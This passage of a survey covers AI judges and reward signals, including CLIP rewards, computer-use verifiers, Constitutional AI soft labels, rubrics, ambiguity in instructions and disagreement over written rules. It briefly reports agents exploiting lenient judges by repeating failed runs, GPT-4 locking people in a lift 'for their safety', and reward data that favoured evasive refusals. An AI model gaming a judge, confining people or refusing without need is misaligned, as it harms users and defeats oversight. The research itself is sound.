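Given short sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated robot learned five of the eight poses that Rocamonde and colleagues tried, with a success rate of 100%. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't reliably tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. The reward also depended on colours and camera position, which the sentences didn't mention. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original colours, in 91% with more realistic ones, and in 100% once the researchers also moved the camera.

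Larger models judged better. Training with three smaller versions of CLIP produced no successful kneeling, while training with the largest produced a 100% success rate, even though the reward's agreement with human labels had improved gradually with model size. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models judged better. Both results suggest that better models will misjudge less. But Rocamonde and colleagues expect that the reward will still be wrong if the sentence leaves out too much of what the person intends. They recommend monitoring the trained agent independently and, for complex tasks, using a model that can discuss the task with the user.

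A picture of an empty desk matches "a clear desk" about equally well whether the papers are in the drawer or the bin. The score measures how well one sentence fits one picture, and doesn't represent the different things the sentence might mean. Although it varies smoothly, it isn't a degree of confidence, so a cosine of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance that the user would be happy.

### Did the computer task succeed?

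Agents that operate a browser or a desktop produce long records of screenshots, clicks and typed text, and researchers increasingly use a model to judge whether the agent completed the task. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, includes a typical prompt. It gives the judge the instruction and the record, asks whether the agent "achieves the intended goal", and requires an explanation followed by TRUE or FALSE. The judge can mention in its explanation that the instruction was ambiguous, but it must still choose one of the two verdicts.

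*AgentRewardBench* (2025) tests such judges by comparing their verdicts with expert labels on web tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 292 of these labelled runs, 32% of which had succeeded. Judges that write out their answers were correct in 77–89% of their passes, but they passed only 35–65% of the successful runs. Kev-4B, a specialised decision model, passed 88% of the successful runs, but only 65.3% of its passes were correct. These figures imply that it also passed roughly 22% of the failed runs. Missed successes mostly slow training down, but passing failed runs rewards them, so an agent can learn to produce more failures of the same kind (see "How agents exploit a language model's judgement").

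False-positive rates vary a lot between settings. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a vision-language judge accepted 15.4% of failed runs on a set of phone tasks and 27.9% on a set of desktop tasks. *VeriCUA* proposes an alternative judge that inspects the application before writing its checks and may decline to decide. On the phone tasks, it decided 82% of the cases and got 95.1% of those right, with a false-positive rate of 7.7%. For training, *VeriCUA* suggests counting undecided cases as failures to avoid rewarding bad runs by mistake. But the agent then gets the same reward of 0 whether the judge was undecided or found that the run had failed.

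Some systems have a model write a program to check each task. In *SCALECUA* (2026), such programs agreed with human experts on 82.5% of 160 runs. Human labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that the annotators of *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successful, and rejected 8. In one of those 8, the agent was asked to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. Some of the errors attributed to judges may therefore be errors in the human labels.

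Judges seem to do worst with the unstated part of an instruction. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that checks of the final state don't cover how the agent got there, which people often care about. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the judges that write out their answers had F1 scores, which combine missed cases with false alarms, of 84–90% for noticing that an agent was repeating itself. They scored only 27–34% for unintended side effects, though this figure is rough because only 19 runs had them. Throwing away a tax form while clearing a desk is such a side effect, since the user never mentioned the form.

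### Choosing between two attempts

Judging which of two attempts is better is often easier than scoring either one. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model's choices between pairs of responses to train a chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic to be harmless. They replaced the human labels for harm normally used in this training with 16 written principles, which they call a constitution.

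In the first stage, an assistant answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer according to a principle, and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers produces a better starting model. In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each request. A separate language model judges them, given the conversation and one principle drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers collected 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

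They did not simply record which answer won. The prompt ends just before the judge's reply, and the system records how probable the judge finds each label as the next piece of text. If (A) has probability 0.42 and (B) has 0.28, with the rest spread over other continuations, rescaling the two gives

p = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6

This is a soft label. A hard label would turn it into 1, a plain win for (A).

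The next step is to fit a preference model, a network r that gives each answer y to a request x a number. The gap between two answers, d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), predicts how often the first should win, through σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Lee and colleagues fit soft labels with a cross-entropy loss, which for two answers is

L = −[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)]

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the best gap is d = log(p/(1 − p)). A label of 0.6 gives a best gap of 0.41, and a label of 0.99 gives 4.6. A hard label of 1 has no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

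Once the preference model is ready, the assistant trains on its scores, and training no longer uses the judge. (Motif, a game-playing system covered in "How agents exploit a language model's judgement", also builds its reward from a model's choices between pairs.) Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because the assistant trained on human labels was tested on a different reading of "harmless" from the one it had learned. The crowdworkers who supplied those labels chose the more harmless answer and often rewarded evasive refusals. For the final test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained any objection.

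The random choice of principle also affects what the preference model learns. Suppose ten of the 16 principles favour one kind of answer and six favour the other. Over many similar pairs, the preference model will learn a label of about 10/16, or 0.63. It would learn the same number from a single principle that the judge found hard to apply. Bai and colleagues report that mixing principles made the preference model more robust, but the mixture no longer shows that the principles conflicted. (How far models agree about what a rule requires is a matter for "Whether language models hold more than one reading of an instruction".)

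### How well the choices match people's

Lee and colleagues tested AI labels against human labels for the same task with everything else held equal, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They called training on AI labels RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, and preferred those from the model trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Raters were evenly split when they compared the two trained models directly. For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels. The researchers estimated that each comparison cost $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person, which explains much of the method's appeal.

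The judge agreed with human choices between summaries 78% of the time, while human annotators agree with each other 73–77% of the time. But Lee and colleagues had kept only the pairs for which the human annotator was very confident, so the comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the judge's probability as a stand-in for the probability that a human would prefer one answer. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the ideal label is 0.7. The comparison can't show whether the soft labels are accurate as probabilities, because Lee and colleagues rounded each label to a win or a loss before checking it and had already removed the pairs where human opinion was least certain.

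A label near 0.5 can also result from the judge favouring an answer for its position. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the smallest judge still chose the same position in 56% of cases, and the largest in 18%. They therefore gave the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This is a sensible correction, since a judge that gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first then averages 0.5. But the label is also 0.5 when the judge gives equal weight to two conflicting readings of the instruction, and the preference model has no information to distinguish the two cases.

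### Confidence after step-by-step reasoning

Bai and colleagues also had the judge reason step by step before choosing. This made large models noticeably more accurate on test questions, but the judge usually stated its choice in the reasoning, so the probabilities used as soft labels were close to 0 or 1. The researchers found these labels poorly calibrated, and assistants trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so the researchers used 40–60% for their main results.

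It is easy to see why the confidence appears. Let z stand for a possible line of reasoning. The judge's overall probability of choosing (A) is

P(A) = Σ P(z) × P(A | z)

where the sum runs over all the lines of reasoning it might write. Suppose (A) puts the papers in the drawer and (B) puts them in the bin. If 70% of the possible lines of reasoning conclude that the papers matter and 30% that they are rubbish, P(A) is about 0.7. But the system samples only one z, and once it is on the page, P(A | z) is about 0.99 or 0.01. This number is a reasonable prediction of the next letter after that text. It is not the judge's degree of belief that (A) is better, because the choice of reading happened earlier, when the model sampled the reasoning.

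One could estimate P(A) by sampling many lines of reasoning and averaging. Averaging five slightly improved accuracy on Bai and colleagues' test questions. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16, agreement with humans fell from 78.0% to 76.2% with little randomness in the sampling and to 72.8% with a lot, perhaps because random sampling produces worse reasoning. Both results concern accuracy, and an average could pick the better option less often yet still better reflect how divided the model's judgments are.

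The middle band doesn't recover the lost probability, because it turns both 0.61 and 0.9999 into 0.60, which preserves the winner but discards nearly everything about the margin. If the judge is right more than 60% of the time when it names a winner, 0.60 is also badly calibrated, this time because it is underconfident. Bai and colleagues chose the band because the trained assistant behaved better. That is a good reason to choose a training setting, but it means readers shouldn't treat the 60% in their data as a belief about what the principle requires.

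Even a cautious label can produce a policy that shows no caution. Lee and colleagues trained their policy to maximise

(1 − β) × reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

with β = 0.05. The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The best possible policy for this objective multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e¹⁹ᵈ, where d is the reward gap and 19 is 0.95/0.05. A label of 0.6 gives eᵈ = 1.5. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the best policy prefers the favoured one by 1.5¹⁹ to 1, or about 2,200 to 1. With a label of 0.7, the odds are almost 10 million to 1. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes in that direction. For the robot, a judge that leaned only slightly towards the drawer would produce a policy that nearly always used it, and a judge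 that leaned slightly the other way would do the same for the bin.

### Marking against a rubric

A rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A second model checks the answer against each criterion separately. The reward is

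r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall.

The same formula works for the desk. Suppose that in one run the robot throws the papers away and has the desk empty when the doorbell rings. In another it puts the papers in the drawer in order, but the cable is still on the desk when the guests arrive. The mug survives both runs. Here are the rewards under three possible rubrics:

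| Criteria and weights | Bin run | Drawer run |
|---|---|---|
| Desk empty (1.0), mug intact (1.0), papers kept in order (0.3) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Desk empty (0.7), mug intact (1.0), papers kept in order (1.0) | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Desk empty (1.0), mug intact (1.0), loose papers thrown out (0.7) | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The judge makes no mistakes in any row. The first two rubrics contain the same criteria, so only the weights determine which run wins. The third replaces one criterion, which makes the papers count as rubbish. So whoever writes the rubric chooses a reading of "clear the desk" before the judge evaluates any run. People can still see that choice and object to it, as they can with reward code.

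A low weight can reflect either uncertainty or a weak preference, and the number alone doesn't distinguish them. A model might give the papers a weight of 0.3 because it estimates a 30% chance that they are essential, or because it is certain that the owner would slightly prefer to keep them. The bin run earns 0.87 in both cases, although there is good reason to ask the owner in the first case and hardly any in the second. Yes-or-no marks also hide uncertainty, because a judge that is 55% sure that the papers are in order has to give the same 1 as a judge that is certain. Gunjal and colleagues note that the marks could be continuous, but they used yes-or-no marks in their experiments.

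Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, so that the model decides how much each criterion counts. This gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on ratings made without a rubric. Fixed weights are easier to inspect, but the team found them brittle. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Weights may matter little on average over many medical questions but still determine the result in individual cases like the desk.

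Their published examples show how a generated rubric can commit to an interpretation that nobody chose. One chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers", probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid that doesn't mention them, but the model wrote a criterion, labelled Important, that the answer should explain how immulcifiers could modify solubility. An answer that asked what the word meant would probably score lower on this criterion than one that confidently explained it.

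The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers rubrics that penalise unsound steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right, and work in which combining rubrics with automatic checks did better than using either alone. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) addresses training in fields where no automatic check exists. For agents that use computers, *OpenComputer* (2026) replaces the judge's marks with checks run by a program, and the reward is the fraction that pass. This reduces misjudging, but giving every check equal weight is still a choice. Losing a file lowers the reward no more than misnaming it, unless several checks cover the loss.

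How well a rubric works depends heavily on where its criteria come from. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. When the model writing the rubrics could consult reference answers, the trained model scored 35.9% on HealthBench, about the same as with rubrics written by people (34.8%). Without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. Nobody has a reference answer for "Clear the desk before my guests arrive", so a model writing a rubric for it has to base the criteria and weights on its own guess about what the person wants. The rubric looks equally definite whether that guess is good or bad.

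## Whether language models hold more than one reading of an instruction

The guess behind a rubric for the desk may be the model's only reading of what the person meant. But the model may also have some estimate of what else the person could have meant, in which case the rubric left out information that a better system could use.

A usable distribution must cover the readings people mean, give them calibrated weights, and affect the reward or the action. Each requirement has its own test, and a model can pass one and fail the others. For example, a model asked what "clear the desk" might mean could cover the readings well by listing the bin, the drawer and the dining table as places for the papers. It could still be badly calibrated, giving the bin 95% when only a fifth of the people who say this want their papers thrown out. It could also write the same reward code whatever readings it had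 listed.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It doesn't output probabilities for meanings, so researchers have to infer them, and different methods can give different results.

The most direct method turns the readings into lettered options and records the probability the model gives each letter, as Bai and colleagues did for their soft labels. This gives precise numbers from a single call, but the readings must be listed first. If the model answers in its own words instead, the probability of one reading is split among many tokens ("bin", "wastebasket", "recycle") and must be summed. A token's probability may also measure the wrong thing. Toney and Wails's *Certain but not Probable?* distinguishes a model's certainty about its output from the probability of the outcome it describes. For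 example, a model asked to call a fair coin might write "heads" with probability 0.95 and still answer "50%" when asked for the chance of heads.

Repeated sampling doesn't require a list of possible readings. The researcher asks for an answer many times and counts how often each reading appears. This can easily miss rare readings, since one with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample is absent from ten samples about 35% of the time. The counts also depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. If a single token decides between two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 69/31 at 0.5, and at zero the model always picks the more likely reading.

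Even at the normal temperature, samples show what the model does, which can differ from what it would estimate. Suppose a model would estimate a 60% chance that the papers matter, and it can't ask whether they do. Keeping them is the best choice every time, so all fifty samples would put them in a drawer, and none would show the 40% chance that they don't matter.

The remaining method is to ask the model to list the possible readings or give a probability for each. This can bring out readings that the model would never have acted on. But asking for several readings implies that they exist, so the model may invent some. The model also generates a stated probability, such as "60%", as text, and nothing in ordinary training forces it to match how often that reading would appear in sampling.

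In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of getting GPT-5.5 to give the different answers to an ambiguous question. They used 100 factual questions with carefully checked answers, and they knew which of those answers the model could give when the question was specific enough. Asking for a single answer fifty times recovered 58% of these answers on average, while asking once for a list of plausible answers recovered 69%, with slightly more wrong entries.

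All these methods can also report high confidence in a misreading. The paper *Position* describes current uncertainty methods as "just unsupervised clustering" and argues that most of them measure how consistent a model's outputs are with each other and cannot measure whether they are correct. A model that chose the bin in every sample would look certain even if the owner wanted to keep the papers.

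### Which readings a model can produce

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an early broad test of coverage. It has 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous, with rewrites by linguists that spell out each reading. For example, "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. It contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" only under the first reading.

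Nine crowdworkers looked at each ambiguous example and disagreed a lot when they had to choose one label. They accepted the linguists' rewrites as possible interpretations 96.7% of the time, and most of the disagreement disappeared when they labelled each rewrite separately. So people who seemed to disagree had often seen the same meanings but picked different ones.

Liu and colleagues then tested six language models in up to three ways. GPT-4 did best at writing out the readings, but crowdworkers judged its answers correct for only 32% of examples, compared with 90% for the linguists' answers. GPT-4 scored 63% on a true-or-false test about what a sentence could mean, compared with 50% for guessing. It also gave contradictory answers for 76% of pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first, and that it could *only* mean the second.

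The third test didn't ask about ambiguity at all. Take an ambiguous sentence a and one of its readings d. The researchers had the model continue the text after d, and measured how much less probable the same continuations became after a:

D = average of log [P(c | d) / P(c | a)] over continuations c of d

If D is small, a model given only the ambiguous sentence already predicts the kind of text that follows from that reading. A model passed an example if D was smaller for every true reading than for a distractor with one noun replaced, such as "library" for "school". FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, passed 81% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, although none of the readings it had written out were correct. The distractor was fairly easy to tell apart from the true readings, because changing a noun often changes the topic, but the contrast suggests that a model's predictions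 can reflect a reading that the model can't state. GPT-4 couldn't be tested this way because its software didn't expose the necessary probabilities. All six models are long out of date, so the 32% is now mostly of historical interest.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, also looked inside models for knowledge that their answers didn't show. They asked four small open models whether sentences were ambiguous. The models did badly, with average accuracy between 36% and 53% on sentences like "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either person might have the telescope. The researchers then trained *linear probes* on two of the models. These are simple classifiers that predict a label, here "ambiguous" or "unambiguous", from the numbers inside the network as it processes a word. At the last noun and the final punctuation mark, the probes were right at least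 90% of the time.

Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that the models represent ambiguity but fail to use it in their answers. But the probe evidence comes from only 142 variants of the telescope sentence, and the label depended mostly on the noun that replaced "telescope". "Binoculars" kept the sentence ambiguous, while "book" or "dress" made one reading absurd. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the noun is something people see with, which any language model must represent for other reasons. Such a probe also only classifies a sentence as ambiguous or not, and doesn't recover its readings.

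Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ambiguity that the earlier work treated as one. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. For a question x, W(x) is the set of answers that are correct under some reading, and its size is the *world ambiguity*. M(x) is the subset of those answers that a particular model can supply, and its size is the *model ambiguity*. A model that knows only the 2016 film can supply only one answer, even though the question is ambiguous.

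Their method, CircleClar, estimates M(x) in a circle, using nothing but the model's replies:

1. Ask the model six times for all plausible answers, and pool them.
2. For each answer, ask for a rewritten question to which it would be the only correct answer, without naming the answer.
3. Put each rewritten question to the model ten times.
4. Keep an answer if it is the most common reply to its own question and makes up at least 60% of the replies.

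Checking that a clarified question leads back to the same answer removes readings the model invented. If the model proposes a third actor, it will struggle to write a question that reliably leads back to that name. In the desk example, the same check would turn "papers in the drawer" into a clearer instruction, such as "Clear the desk, but I need those papers tomorrow", and test whether the model still puts the papers in the drawer.

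CircleClar recovered the sets of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, with the largest gains on small models. When Tang and colleagues instead asked once for a list, the average F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong answers, was 23% for a small open model (Qwen3-4B) and 68% for GPT-5.5 on the checked questions. Larger models also had a larger M(x) on average, but even the strongest model stayed well short of the average number of answers the questions allowed.

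It is hard to say how much of this shortfall would carry over to instructions. Some of it must be missing trivia, since a model whose training data lacked the 2016 cast list can't supply Johansson however well it interprets the question. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer. An instruction like "clear the desk" doesn't require such facts, so a model's coverage of its readings could well be better than these figures. However, the annotators could check the possible answers about a film against published sources, whereas there is no complete list of what people want done with their papers.

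### Whether the weights match people's

CircleClar treats every recovered answer alike. A system that must choose between the bin and the drawer also needs their relative likelihood, for example that one is four times as likely as the other.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether standard estimates of a model's uncertainty still work when a question has several right answers. They found that the estimates performed well on unambiguous questions and close to randomly on ambiguous ones. The simplest of these estimates measures how much a model's answers vary. Variation is a sign of ignorance when a question has only one right answer, but if it has two, a model that gives each half the time may know that both are right or may be guessing. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) accordingly treats gaps in knowledge, natural variety in outputs and ambiguity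 in the input as separate sources of uncertainty.

To test the weights, Tomov and colleagues needed a correct distribution to compare them against. According to *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), they counted how often each valid answer appears alongside the question's keywords in three large collections of text. This method has the advantage of not depending on any model's output, but it measures how often people write about an answer, which may differ from how often they mean it. For example, there is probably far more text about throwing away old paperwork than about leaving it where it was, because people rarely have reason to write about the second.

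Another approach, taken in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), is to test whether the scores a judge model might give are more spread out where human ratings differ more. On 961 comparisons with several human verdicts each, the correlation was weak in most settings and absent for one small model in one setting. On another dataset, it was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. A single judge's spread is therefore a weak predictor of where people will disagree, too weak to justify treating its probabilities as shares of human opinion.

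Comparing several models gives a better signal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labelled texts from 14 studies that human coders had already labelled. The models disagreed with each other much more on the texts that had divided the humans. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a similar result for judicial opinions, where models hesitated on the same kinds of question as human annotators. When a model disagreed with the annotators, it had usually answered "uncertain" and had seldom taken the opposite view.

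These results show which texts raise more doubt, but not whether models are as divided as people. They would look the same if every model turned a 70/30 split among people into 95/5 and a 55/45 split into 80/20, because the texts would still rank in the same order. Difficulty can also produce the pattern even if people and models don't recognize the same alternative meanings, since a text that is hard to follow confuses both.

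There is good reason to expect weights like 95/5, because *post-training* tends to make a model's outputs more uniform. In this stage, a commercial model that has learned to predict text is made into a helpful assistant using example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks the loss of diversity through the published stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models, using 13 models and 15 tasks. The same training method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the data the model had been trained on before. The loss was in the model's parameters and wasn't caused by making the model reason step by step before answering.

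*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the narrowing to the objective of reinforcement learning itself. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a model puts the papers in the drawer with probability 0.5, on a shelf with 0.3 and in the bin with 0.2. The reward is 1 for the drawer or the shelf and 0 for the bin, so the average reward J is 0.8. In the textbook version of the update, with one adjustable score per option, the logarithm of the odds between drawer and shelf grows at the rate

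(0.5 − 0.3) × (1 − J) = 0.04

The two options earn the same reward, but the drawer's lead grows because the model tries it more often, so training reinforces it more often. The lead stops growing only when the model no longer chooses the bin. The remedy named in that paper's title scales the reward by the inverse of each outcome's probability, so that each try of the rarer option is reinforced more strongly to compensate.

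A model may retain alternative readings even when its output is narrow. A model that always chooses the drawer might still name the shelf when asked, so post-training probably damages sampling more than it damages the other methods. A default that context can't shift would be a worse problem. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) links the collapse onto defaults with a loss of "in-context steerability", which is how well a prompt can move a model towards another perspective. If a description of someone who keeps every scrap of paper left the model's answer unchanged, its posterior would not depend on the context c, as it should under Bayes' rule.

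Some distributions may also be harder to learn in the first place. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyse the last layer of a language model, which turns a list of h numbers representing the text so far into a score for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary. They suppose that each stretch of text has k equally likely next tokens, and ask how many such stretches, n, the layer can store. The stored items interfere with each other, and the variance of this interference is about nk/(hd). Recall works while the interference is small compared with the signal, which limits n to a number proportional to

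hd / k

Doubling the number of plausible next tokens halves the number of contexts that the layer can store accurately. Distributions with more plausible next tokens also take longer to learn, and the researchers report the same signs in language models trained on real text.

Zucchet and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean any spread of probability over next tokens, so their theory doesn't prove that models can't represent ambiguous instructions. "The cat sat on the" has one meaning but many possible next words. The question "Should the robot (A) keep the papers or (B) throw them away?" contains all the doubt about the owner's intent, but only two tokens can sensibly follow it. With k = 2, the model needs only twice the capacity that a certain answer requires. The theory therefore gives more reason to distrust probabilities spread over hundreds of phrasings than probabilities split between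 two letters.

### Whether behaviour depends on the readings

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared models' ability to recognise ambiguous questions with how they respond to them. They put 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models in two ways. In one, the model had to say whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it only had to answer the question, and another model checked whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

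Most models recognised ambiguous questions as ambiguous, often 60–80% of the time, but they nearly always picked one interpretation and answered it. Typically, over 95% of replies contained a direct answer, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie suggest that training causes this, because human raters reward replies that look helpful and a question looks less helpful than an answer.

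The gap is real, but the results on both sides of it need qualification. Many of the models also called unambiguous questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a general tendency to say yes. GPT-4 instead tended to say no, and caught only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. In the answering condition, the models were told to answer directly and nobody was there to reply to a question, so answering was arguably right. The ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, were also well behind the best available when the paper appeared.

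People often don't ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines recorded dialogues in which people cooperate on a task, and finds that the humans rarely asked about ambiguous wording. They acted on a guess and sorted out the consequences later, while language models sometimes did ask. Silence alone is therefore poor evidence that someone has considered only one reading. It can be a reasonable policy when mistakes are cheap and easy to undo, which is true of a misplaced building block and false of a tax form in a rubbish truck. (When a question is worth its cost is a subject for "Acting under uncertainty about what was meant: averaging, caution and asking".)

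Newer benchmarks give agents longer tasks and the chance to ask questions. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from detailed instructions and gives agents a tool to question a simulated user who has seen the original version. It records how often agents ask and how much their performance improves per question, so an agent that asks about everything gets little credit. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares six incomplete versions of each task with the complete one, and counts runs in which the agent asks for information or permission. The comparison shows whether an agent is responding to the missing information or asks just as often when nothing is missing.

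An agent can also act on its doubt without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which covers agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts their behaviour into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no awareness of the ambiguity. In the desk example, an agent taking the second option would send a message saying "I'm assuming you want the papers kept." The owner can correct the assumption, provided the message arrives before the rubbish is collected.

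*AM-Bench* and *LHAW* start from a complete instruction and delete part of it, so the deleted part serves as the true intent. This makes scoring possible but leaves only one correct reading per task. An agent that weighed three sensible readings and chose one that didn't match the deleted part would fail, as would an agent that never noticed the gap.

Tang and colleagues tested more directly whether models use multiple readings, by asking when a model should answer, ask for clarification or abstain. The model should abstain if it can supply no valid answer, answer if it can supply one, and ask if it can supply several. Writing this rule into the prompt hardly helped. Having the model list the possible answers first and a program count them worked best overall. The models could supply the information the rule required, but mostly failed to apply it unless something outside them made them list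 the answers.

### Disagreement over what a written rule requires

Models that judge behaviour against written principles can be unsure what those principles mean, just as they can be unsure what a user means by a question or a request. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. Told later that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm. GPT-4 interpreted "harm" differently the second time, although the law was the same.

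Legal systems keep such readings in check with tools such as precedent, appeal courts, and agencies that turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has almost none of these. To measure the problem, they used 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models, and real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged whether replies complied with the rules, first on 1,000 conversations for all 56 rules and then on 5,000 for the rules the researchers studied more closely.

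They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share P(y) of the judges gives verdict y, the entropy is

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

For yes-or-no verdicts from five judges, the entropy is 0 bits when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues report as their main result that 20 of the 56 rules lacked consensus in more than half of the conversations. Two of those rules, including one that requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", lacked consensus in more than 85% of them.

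Lacking consensus here means that at least one of the five judges dissented. If each judge independently strayed from a common verdict 13% of the time, the panel would disagree in about half of all cases. Some of the disagreement can therefore come from careless judging, as well as from real differences in interpretation. Anthropic had written the rules for choosing the better of two replies, and He and colleagues turned them into absolute demands, which can be harder to apply. Judges can fairly easily tell which of two replies to a cruel request does more to oppose cruelty, but many random conversations have nothing to do with the rule, as when a judge must decide whether a recipe for carrot cake meets the demand that it "must discourage and oppose torture".

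One way to reduce disagreement among judges is to tell them all how to read a rule, without changing the rule. He et al. wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal practice. The judge sticks to the text under the narrow strategy, considers the rule's purpose under the broad one, and follows more specific legal maxims under the other ten. With no strategy in the prompt, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most read a few rules narrowly, such as one against toxicity and racism. The researchers tested the 12 strategies on the five rules that had divided the panel most. For every rule, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the prompt gave no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

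The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues simulated 12 interpreters by prompting a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with each of the 12 strategies in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, it wrote ten candidates per round and the system kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement among the interpreters and penalizing rewrites that changed too many characters. They then measured the entropy on the 5,000 conversations, which they had kept out of the rewriting.

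| Subject of the rule | Original demand | Revised demand | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | Respect | Not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | Respect | Contain nothing that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
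| Overall threats to humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An 11-to-1 split among the interpreters has an entropy of 0.41, so disagreement over the rule about overall threats fell from the equivalent of one dissenter in every conversation to one in about every twelve conversations.

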